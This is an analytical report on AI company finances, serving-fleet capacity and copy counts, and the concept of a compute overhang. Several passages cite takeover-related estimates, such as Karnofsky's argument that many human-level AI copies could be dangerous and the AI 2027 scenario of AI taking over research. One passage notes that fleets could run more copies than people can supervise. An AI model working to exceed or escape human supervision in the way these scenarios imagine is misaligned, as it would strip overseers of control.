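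| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In the last quarter of 2025, each dollar spent on compute brought in less than 70 cents of revenue. Revenue then grew much faster than compute spending until the middle of 2026. Each additional dollar of compute spending came with about $3 of additional revenue between the first and second quarters, but $1.25 between the second and third. Some of the new compute was for research and wasn't meant to raise revenue that quarter, but the high price of short-term capacity clearly contributed to the drop.

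The third-quarter loss also includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Its adjusted measure also excludes share-based pay, which gives a profit of about $2.5 billion, or a margin of 15 percent. Excluding the donations makes sense for judging the business of selling tokens, if they don't recur at that size. But share-based pay is a regular cost of keeping staff, and shareholders bear it through a smaller stake in the company.

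Sacra attributes $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. These become more valuable as the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, even though it isn't a cost of serving AI. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

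### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's figures are older and much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

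Better margins on serving could not have closed a gap of that size. At a gross margin of 50 percent, OpenAI would have spent $6.5 billion on serving its users. Without that expense, it would still have lost more than $14 billion.

Revenue growth could close the gap if the other costs stayed the same. At a 50 percent margin, those costs were about $27.5 billion, and OpenAI would have needed $55 billion in revenue to cover them. At 30 percent, the lower estimate that FutureSearch cites, it would have needed $83 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest monthly revenue times twelve) had passed $25 billion by February 2026. OpenAI's other costs will not have stayed the same over that period.

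### Paying for capacity years ahead

Data centers take years to build, so developers have to order capacity long before they know whether customers will want it. By early November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Sacra gives the timing:

| When Anthropic expects the cost | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
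| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | About $378 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion |

The first row is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The second row averages about $116 billion a year. Anthropic would need revenue of around $200 billion a year to bring in $1.72 for each of those dollars, as it did in the third quarter. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

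Anthropic has committed to spend far more on infrastructure than its customers have committed to spend with Anthropic. Tully reports that 70 percent of its $630 billion in infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Most customers pay for what they use and can cut back at short notice. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

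Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives two interpretations of the slower growth in the third quarter. If revenue keeps growing exponentially, Anthropic can easily pay for its commitments. If demand for its programming agent and other products is nearly saturated, it could struggle. Growth fell from 144 percent in one three-month period to 47 percent in the next, which is consistent with either interpretation.

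A shortfall in revenue would probably cause losses long before it caused a default. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums are about three times the commitments for the year to September 2027, but less than two years' worth of the average commitments after that.

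Anthropic also relies on other companies' credit. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind part of Anthropic's expansion. The largest piece, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money from investors in stages, buys the racks of chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of any remaining loss.

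The interest rates reflect how risky investors think the debt is. The largest part, $24 billion backed by a promise from Broadcom, pays 5.75 percent. Another $4.5 billion has no such backing and pays 8.5 percent. Its holders are also repaid only after the other investors, so the difference in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise.

Another $15.2 billion finances five data centers. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them from their owners and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the owners' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

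Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in AI computing. This is plausible, especially since much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue took off. But investors' willingness to lend is weak evidence that Anthropic will be profitable, because Broadcom and Google carry much of the risk and both earn money when developers use more TPUs. The leases also turn a cost that could vary with demand into a fixed one. Repaying $34.5 billion evenly over five years would take $6.9 billion a year before interest, however many tokens Anthropic sells.

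### How long a model earns money

Whether research spending eventually pays off depends on how long each model earns money before a better one replaces it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $2 billion over the next year, doubling the company's money. If the company spends $3 billion on the next model during that year, it still reports a loss of $1 billion. A company can repeat this with ever larger models and lose more each year, even though every model earns more than it cost to develop.

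If the model sells for only six months, it earns $1 billion and just breaks even. If it sells for three months, the company loses half of what it spent. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on the size of the losses but disagree about what they mean.

Recent models have been replaced quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI was measuring the speed of Claude Opus 4.7. By August customers were using Opus 5, and by November Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5. But developers don't necessarily start from scratch with each new version, and much of the research behind one model carries over to the next.

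Customers can carry over from one model to the next too. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with it, according to Rijo. If customers stay through several versions, the company earns back the cost of research over the whole customer relationship, and the life of any one model matters less.

But a developer can lose those customers quickly if its models fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become less attractive relative to those of OpenAI and others. He expects growth to pick up again. Sacra finds that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them with each release. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after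 Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so a few such decisions could noticeably reduce it.

Open-weight models add to the pressure. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2.6 scored close to GPT-5 within nine months of GPT-5's release. Kimi's output tokens cost less than a seventh as much as those of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A developer that stops improving its models may therefore have less than a year before customers can get something similar at close to the cost of serving it. Customers can also build on open models themselves. For example, the coding tool Cursor's Composer 2.5 model is based on Kimi K2.5.

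Cheap alternatives haven't yet destroyed the leading developers' margins. Anthropic earned its 85 percent margin while selling tokens for several times the price of Kimi's. Its revenue also grew by $5.4 billion that quarter, far more than its $600 million in price cuts and discounts. Many customers will evidently pay more for a better model, but open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge extra for the same level of performance.

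This makes it hard to see research as a temporary expense. If Anthropic had spent nothing on research in the first half of 2026, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion, but it could not have sustained that profit for long. Mowshowitz goes further and reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own research. If so, research is a permanent cost of staying in the market, and faster progress would shorten the life of each model further.

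The developers have been more hopeful in their own forecasts. Galileo Research (2026), citing financial projections leaked to the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion a year, while OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion in 2028. After such a peak, growing sales would spread the cost of research over more tokens. Anthropic has committed to over $100 billion a year of compute from late 2027, which fits a $30 billion peak only if most of that capacity serves customers. That would be a large change from 2026.

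Even if research spending never ends, a company that grows faster than its research budget will eventually make money, because research costs about the same whether the resulting model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. The danger is that several companies have to match each other's research budgets while competition holds down their prices. The largest sellers might then do well while smaller developers with equally efficient serving lose money.

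### When a 50 percent gross margin is enough

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year serving paying customers and earns a 50 percent gross margin with its fleet full, so its revenue is $20 billion. It also spends $6 billion on research and training and $3 billion on staff and everything else, which leaves a profit of $1 billion. The table changes one condition at a time and keeps the other costs the same. After the price cut in the fifth row, the company would have to sell 50 percent more tokens to break even.

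| Condition | Revenue | Costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $20 billion | $19 billion | +$1 billion |
| Research and training cost as much as serving | $20 billion | $23 billion | −$3 billion |
| Free users receive a third of all tokens | $20 billion | $24 billion | −$4 billion |
| Half of the serving chips cost twice as much | $20 billion | $24 billion | −$4 billion |
| Competition cuts prices by 20 percent | $16 billion | $19 billion | −$3 billion |
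| Demand fills only half of the fleet | $10 billion | $19 billion | −$9 billion |
| Sales and serving costs both double | $40 billion | $29 billion | +$11 billion |

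## How many copies of a model a fleet could run at once

A copy of a model is one running stream of tokens that works on its own task. Copies don't need their own chips or their own set of weights. When Finn's two H100s answer 64 requests in a batch, they are running 64 copies of Llama. The number of copies a fleet can run is

copies = fleet throughput ÷ speed per copy

Epoch AI's totals for Kimi K2.6, on the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, assume that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing by 35 gives the largest number of copies:

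| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The bottom row is closest to how companies now use AI. Long agent sessions dominated the traffic on commercial AI services by August 2026, according to Quilici and colleagues. But 14 million copies is probably too low for agents. Reusing cached prompts could raise total output to as much as 1.8 billion tokens per second, enough for about 50 million copies.

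Even more agents could have a session open, since an agent waiting for a program to finish produces no tokens. Its session still takes up memory, and at 4.5 gigabytes of cache per session, the racks have room for about 170 million sessions of this length.

Throughput depends on speed, so changing only the speed in the formula gives the wrong number of copies. For DeepSeek R1 on B200 chips, raising the speed from 50 to 125 tokens per second cuts each chip's throughput to about a seventh. Each copy also uses 2.5 times as many tokens per second, so the number of copies falls by a factor of about 17.

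No company has all of these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With that share, they could together run 3 to 4 million of the 14 million copies if they stopped all training and research. The totals are a year old, however. Epoch AI projected that capacity would grow by a factor of 3.4 in that time, and Li measured a factor of 4.6 for the year to mid-2026. Growth in that range would raise the 14 million copies to between 49 and 66 million now.

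A model with ten times as many active parameters needs ten times as much arithmetic for its weights. If attention grows in proportion, the number of copies falls to a tenth, or 57 million with the shortest prompts and 1.4 million with the longest. If developers put most of the new parameters into the experts, attention grows less and the drop is smaller. Attention is already most of the arithmetic for a 128,000-token prompt, so if it stayed the same, the number of copies would fall by only about half.

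Such a model also might not reach 35 tokens per second. Its ten trillion total parameters would take up 5 terabytes in 4-bit form. A GB200 rack needs 29 milliseconds to fetch them at the bandwidth Epoch AI fitted to real systems, and the fixed delay adds another 5. That limits each copy to 29 tokens per second unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per fetch.

### Counting copies from a training run

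Many published estimates start from the number of chips used to train a model rather than the number in the world, because the company that trained the model can then use the same chips to run it.

Training a dense model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Serving takes only the forward pass. Suppose the cluster trained on *D* tokens in a time *T*, and that its utilisation when serving is *u* times its utilisation in training. Then in the same time it can serve

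u × (6 × parameters × D) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3uD tokens

A run with 15 trillion tokens in 90 days is a useful example. A value of 0.3 for *u* fits GPT-4 on A100 chips, if training reaches about a third of the chips' peak speed and generating text about a tenth:

3 × 0.3 × 15 trillion tokens ÷ 7.8 million seconds = 1.7 million tokens per second

The fleet could run about 35,000 copies at once at 50 tokens per second each. This figure counts every token the chips process, so the number would be lower if the copies had to read long prompts.

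The number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size. A model ten times as large needs a cluster ten times as large to train on the same data in the same time, and that cluster can run as many copies of the larger model as the old cluster could of the smaller one. More training data or a shorter training run raises the number. So a fixed fleet runs fewer copies as models grow, while the number that each new training cluster could run has tended to rise.

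*u* is the least certain term in the formula. Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts lower it. Serving a model in 4-bit numbers after training it in 8-bit or 16-bit raises *u*.

Reinforcement learning weakens the rule further. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, software grades them, and the model learns from the results. Making the attempts is ordinary inference. If the model generates *k* tokens for each token it trains on, the training takes longer, and the number of tokens that the same chips could serve in that time becomes

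(3u + k) × D

Dean (2025) guesses in *Compute Forecast* that OpenAI had GPT-4o generate about 500 trillion tokens in 2024 to make training data for its reasoning models, and kept roughly one token in 16. With *k* at 16 and *u* at 0.3, the chips could serve 16.9 tokens for each one they trained on, whereas the simple rule gives 0.9. Starting from the run's total arithmetic gives 5.7, about a third of the correct figure, because the chips did most of that arithmetic at the low utilisation of inference.

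With enough reinforcement learning, the rule is hardly needed, because the number of tokens the chips generated during training already shows how many they can serve. This estimate is on the high side, since nobody is waiting for answers during training and the batches can be as large as memory allows. Dean expects post-training, which is mostly reinforcement learning, to grow from 40 percent of a leading company's training compute in 2024 to more than 90 percent in 2027, so estimates based on the size of the training data will become steadily less useful.

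### Published estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one of the largest estimates in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still be dangerous if there were enough of them. His calculation has two inputs, 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level AI and 10^14 FLOP per second to run it:

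10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The chips could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The same division for the 15-trillion-token example gives about 29,000 years of running one copy at 50 tokens per second, before any adjustment for utilisation. Karnofsky's figure is 11,000 times higher because he assumes a much higher ratio of training compute to running compute. He took both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which derives the computing needs of a human-level AI partly from estimates for the human brain, and he chose values that fit such an AI arriving around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run the model is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same training compute could run one copy for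 about 30 million years, or about 10 million if serving had 0.3 times the utilisation of training.

The estimate also assumes that the company can keep using the chips after training. A company that rented them and spent its whole budget on training could not afford to run any copies of the model. This shortage of money would probably be brief, because investors who paid for a speculative training run would have even more reason to pay for running a model that worked.

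Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 report on how quickly AI capabilities could take off, applied the same idea to GPT-4. He estimated that the chips used to train it could run about 300,000 copies in parallel, each producing 10 words per second, for a total of 4 million tokens per second. A cluster that trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could produce that many if *u* were 0.7, but at a *u* of 0.3, it could run only about 130,000 copies at this speed.

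Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the size of clusters projected for about 2027, and had given the same figures in an October 2024 essay. Fortune (2026) reports that he also compares powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, but that number seems to be an illustration rather than a count of instances.

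If human speed means thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens per second, a million instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed would need 83 million to 830 million tokens per second. The 15-trillion-token cluster falls short of even the lower figure by a factor of nearly 50. A cluster that generated 500 trillion tokens in 90 days of reinforcement learning would come much closer, at 64 million per second. "Millions of instances" is therefore plausible for a 2027 cluster at 10 times human speed, but would require far more chips at 100 times.

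Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. It is more detailed than the others and starts from memory bandwidth, which Dean considers the best measure of a fleet's ability to run models. He imagines a 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth, running a model equivalent to a dense one with 10 trillion parameters. The weights take up 5 terabytes and Dean reserves 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 for KV caches. He calculates that this is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. To generate one token for every copy, the chip must read all the weights and caches, about 16 terabytes. Each copy would therefore get 45 tokens per second, and a thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at that speed.

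The same thousand chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each instance of the model would use ten chips and process a batch of only ten. The copies would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

The figure of 440 copies per chip depends on compressed caches. With ordinary attention and the model dimensions Dean gives, each cache would take up 250 gigabytes even in 4-bit numbers, and only 44 would fit. Fitting 440 requires caches about ten times smaller. That is a reasonable assumption, because Kimi's form of attention achieves large savings of this kind.

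Dean projects that the leading company could run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. These copies would use only 6 percent of the company's computing power. His summary gives about a million copies at 500 words per second, which would require 2.6 times as many tokens per second as the year-end figures in his table.

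Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 measures how much work the models could do, not how many copies could run at once. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, running at 5 to 30 percent utilisation, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Under these assumptions, OpenAI could serve 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, would give only about 100,000 workers. This assumes that an AI needs as much computation as a human brain for each second of work. Epoch AI's method instead uses the number of tokens that models need for actual tasks, so it is better suited to estimating what a known model could do.

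01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a rival estimate of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. It assumes that each works 40 hours a week and produces 100 output tokens per second during those hours, or 57.6 million a month. One of its three methods takes the roughly $90 billion a year that AI providers earned in early 2026 and calculates how many workers that money could pay for. This method measures how many workers customers were willing to buy, which can be far fewer than the chips could run.

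Most of these estimates look more alike as totals of tokens per second than as numbers of copies:

| Estimate | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 13 | 4 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |
| Amodei, for each million instances | 1 million | 83 to 830 | 83 to 830 million |
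| 01.me, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 100 | 680 million |

Davidson and Dean both put the number of copies at 300,000, but Dean's copies produce 17 times as many tokens. Dean's early-2027 model also needs about 300 times as much compute per token as Kimi, if its dense-equivalent parameters can be compared directly with Kimi's active parameters. The same chips could run many more copies of a model of Kimi's size.

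The most recent estimate, from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), is that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on today's best models, using chips that mostly don't exist yet. Li and Bye start from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips anyone can make. They convert that memory into a number of GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents each can run. The estimate covers all the chips, including those that companies will want for training, and delays in building data centers could push back when that many agents can run.

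### From copies to finished work

Li and Bye convert agents to full-time employees by comparing hours worked. An agent can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so they count each agent as 4.2 employees, and 33 to 171 million agents as about 140 to 700 million employees. This assumes that an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's. They note that agents can work much faster than people, but that the quality of their work varies.

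Counting tokens avoids that assumption:

workers = copies × tokens per copy per week × share of tasks completed ÷ tokens needed for a person's weekly work

A copy that runs nonstop at 35 tokens per second produces 21 million tokens a week. Epoch AI estimates how many tokens a person's work would take using software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A 40-hour week of such tasks would take 4 to 40 million tokens, so one copy would do the work of between half a person and five people. It would need between 48 minutes and 8 hours for each task.

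The end-2025 fleet could run 14 million copies with long prompts. By this measure, they would be equivalent to between 8 and 76 million workers if every task succeeded and every copy were always busy. If half of the attempts failed and the fleet were busy half of the time, the range would be 2 to 19 million. Counting hours instead would give 60 million.

The range would be even wider for other kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at the speed of thought. For other tasks, no number of tokens is enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. A copy that can do most of a job still needs a person to do the rest.

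People also have to check the work, which can cost more than the tokens. Epoch AI estimates that an hour-long debugging task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends six minutes reviewing the result, the review costs $10. At that rate, one reviewer can check the output of ten workers, so 8 million AI workers would need 800,000 full-time reviewers. If half of the attempts fail, reviewers have to check twice as many to get the same amount of finished work. Automatic tests and other models can do some of the checking, but a fleet could still run more copies than people can supervise.

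Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a share *s* of a project can't be divided, *n* copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

When a tenth of the work is sequential, a hundred copies finish 9.2 times as fast as one, and a million finish 10 times as fast. Phil Trammell similarly argues for Epoch AI that even with millions of virtual researchers, research progress may depend on how well people or AI systems can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

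Speed per copy matters more for such work than the number of copies. A chain of reasoning that needs 100 million tokens, each depending on the ones before, takes 33 days at 35 tokens per second and less than 3 days at 430. A company therefore has reason to accept lower total throughput in exchange for a faster service. Dean expects the preference for speed to grow in 2028, as additional copies become less useful.

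Experiments are another limit, at least in AI research, because they need the same chips as the AI researchers. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 35 percent of its computing power for experiments and 6 percent to run AI researchers. He doesn't expect the 6 percent to rise, because more researchers would leave less computing power for testing their ideas. By his figures, each copy would have about 9 H100-equivalents for experiments. In 2024, by his estimates, OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments and had perhaps a thousand employees, or about 10 chips per person. But the copies would think about 50 times as fast as a person, so they could run only about a fiftieth as many experiments for each hour's worth of human thought.

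In Dean's scenario, AI research nevertheless progresses 2,000 times faster by then. That would require the AI researchers to learn far more from each experiment than people do. If they can't, the same number of copies would produce a much smaller speedup. In fields such as biology or engineering, more serving capacity doesn't speed up experiments, because they use laboratories and factories rather than chips.

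### Fewer copies and better answers

A company can also use its throughput to get better answers instead of more of them. The simplest way is to have several copies attempt the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With room for 14 million copies, the choice looks like this:

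| Attempts per problem | Problems at once | Chance of success if p is 30% | Chance of success if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 million | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.4 million | 97% | 10% |
| 100 | 140,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

For the easier problems, running ten attempts in parallel wastes much of the fleet's capacity. The number of problems solved in each round falls from 4.2 million to about 1.4 million, because most attempts go to problems that another attempt solves. If a program can check the answers, the company does better to make one attempt at a time and stop at the first success, which takes 3.3 attempts on average. It then gets nearly every problem solved without losing throughput, but waits longer for some answers.

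For harder problems, a company may have to make hundreds of attempts to get the one answer it wants. A fleet running 14 million copies is then effectively running 140,000 or fewer for this purpose.

The table assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. It also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, but with a business plan or a medical diagnosis, there may be no reliable way to pick the best of a hundred attempts. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

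Copies can also think for longer before they answer. If they generate ten times as many reasoning tokens per task, the fleet completes a tenth as many tasks, or somewhat fewer because the context gets longer. The number of running copies may hardly change, so counting them would not reveal the drop in completed tasks.

Choosing a larger model also means running fewer copies in exchange for more capability. Li and Bye calculate that chips able to run 33 to 171 million agents on the best models could run about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 11 to 58 times as many. The extra agents are a pure gain for work that DeepSeek V4 Pro does equally well, but they are no use for work it can't do.

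Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. If that rate continues, in less than two years a result that takes a hundred attempts today would cost as much as one attempt does now. The same money would then pay for a hundred times as many such efforts.

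## What a compute overhang is, and how serving capacity sets its size

A compute overhang is the computing capacity that already exists when a new AI capability arrives, beyond what a stated first use of it needs. For example, a company has an overhang if it can run a million copies of a new model but needs only a thousand for the work it cares about most. If the overhang is large, the capability could spread as fast as the company can load software onto chips, rather than only as fast as factories can make more chips.

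### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of a dispute over whether hardware or software was holding AI back. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) took up several AI researchers' argument that computers more powerful than the human brain would soon be cheap, and that human-level AI would probably follow within two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary on his blog, Sandberg (2010) objected that good hardware doesn't necessarily lead to good software. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which ten times as many researchers would not find in a tenth of the time.

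If hardware is the bottleneck, Sandberg argued, researchers will build the first human-level AI on about the most powerful computers they can afford, and will have little computing power left to run more copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving until someone solves the software problem. By then there will be enough computing power to run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version, straight away. He calls this a "hardware overhang". He therefore expected AI to arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and thought the second more dangerous because society would be unprepared.

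Others soon took up the idea. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected the first AI to run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence", according to *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about a "computing overhang" in 2012. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and colleagues, cites their paper and uses the term for cases in which new algorithms get far more out of existing computers.

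In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the overhang as one reason why AI might go from human level to far beyond it quickly. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's post on that chapter, gives his model as

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can improve its AI just by buying more hardware.

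The research group AI Impacts gave the definition people now quote most in *Hardware overhang* (2018). There is an overhang if "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time someone develops the software. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be expensive and would stay rare for a while.

### Four meanings of overhang

People still use the term in different ways despite these definitions. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. He considers this concept useless, because with good enough methods very little hardware would be enough. A claim about surplus hardware makes sense only if it specifies how efficient the software is. He advises people to avoid the term or define it each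 time they use it.

"Compute overhang" has four common meanings. In the original one, hardware accumulates while researchers look for the right software, and they have surplus hardware when they find it.

A surplus can also come from training. Developers need far more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it, so they can run many copies as soon as training ends. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, worked this out for Meta's Llama 3 70B and a cluster of 24,000 H100s:

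24,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second ÷ 40 tokens per second per copy = 1.2 million copies

The figure of 2,000 is close to Finn's theoretical maximum for a model of this size. Real systems reach 20 to 50 percent of that maximum, and at those rates the cluster could run about 250,000 to 640,000 copies. The cluster was also large for the model. At 40 percent utilisation, it could have trained the model on all 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. A company that trained the same model for three months on a smaller cluster could run far fewer copies on it.

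A commenter on the post objected that memory might limit the number of copies before arithmetic does. If human-level AI needed 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's KV cache took up 1 percent as much memory as the weights, a million copies would need on the order of 10 million GPUs. At 8 bits per number, each cache would take up a terabyte, more than 12 H100s can hold. The 1 percent figure is realistic for long contexts, since Kimi's compressed caches are about 1 percent the size of its weights at 128,000 tokens, but the parameter count is much more speculative.

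In debates about regulation, "compute overhang" usually refers to training. If a law capped the largest training run at 10^26 FLOP while developers bought enough chips for a 10^28 FLOP run, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses this meaning, defining the overhang as how far leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. This differs from spare serving capacity, because chips barred from training a bigger model can still serve existing ones. A fleet can therefore have a large training overhang and no capacity to serve more customers.

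The last meaning, often called a capability overhang, is that a model may have abilities nobody has used yet, because nobody has found the right prompts or given it the right tools. This overhang does not depend on the number of chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) describes how agent programs such as Claude Code break a large project into tasks that a model can handle, which lets the model do work it could not do by itself. Such a program can quickly make a model more useful on the same chips. It also tends to use many more tokens, so putting the unused abilities to work can cause a shortage of computing power.

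### The ratio and its baseline

One of devrandom's readers pointed out that the world already has over 8 billion people, and asked why a few million AIs would outcompete them. The question shows what a count of copies leaves out. A million copies are a lot compared with the staff of one company and very few compared with humanity. To measure an overhang, we have to divide by something:

overhang ratio = serving capacity for the new model ÷ capacity that the first use requires

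Both quantities are in output tokens per second, at the same context length and speed per user. A ratio above 1 means chips are left over, and a ratio below 1 means there are too few even for that first use.

With 128,000-token prompts, the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million tokens per second from Kimi K2.6. If a company had a tenth of those chips and finished a model that needed ten times as much computing per token, it could produce 5 million tokens per second by running the new model on all of its chips.

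On the other side of the ratio, Epoch AI's figures imply that a person's full-time work takes 4 to 40 million tokens a week. An AI worker that needs 12 million uses an average of 20 tokens per second around the clock. The table compares a research team of 1,000 with the world's 30 million or so software engineers:

| First use | Tokens per second needed | Ratio for the company | Ratio for all the chips |
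|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers | 20,000 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 30 million software engineers | 600 million | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The company could run 250 such research teams, or do less than 1 percent of the work of the world's software engineers. It could therefore have a huge overhang relative to the team and be desperately short of chips relative to the profession. This choice of baseline matters much more than the number of tokens per worker. Raising that number across its whole range, from 4 million to 40 million a week, lowers the company's ratio for the research team from about 760 to 76, a factor of 10, while switching from the team to the profession divides the ratio by 30,000.

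The right baseline depends on what people are worried about. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a rapid acceleration in AI progress. One company's research would be enough to start that, so a research team is a sensible baseline. For a forecast of how many programmers will lose their jobs, the baseline should be the whole profession.

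The size of the overhang also depends on which fleet is counted. Stein-Perlman argues that the relevant hardware is what one developer could use, rather than the world's supply. For a model whose weights are secret, the company's column is the better one. If the company published the weights, anyone could run the model, and the ratio for all the chips would be more accurate.

### Why peak FLOP/s makes an overhang look too large

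Dividing the company's peak arithmetic speed by the FLOP per token gives a very different picture. Its 4,800 racks have a combined 4-bit speed of about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The new model, with ten times Kimi's active parameters, needs 640 billion FLOP per token for its weights:

4.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s ÷ 640 billion FLOP = 6.6 billion tokens per second

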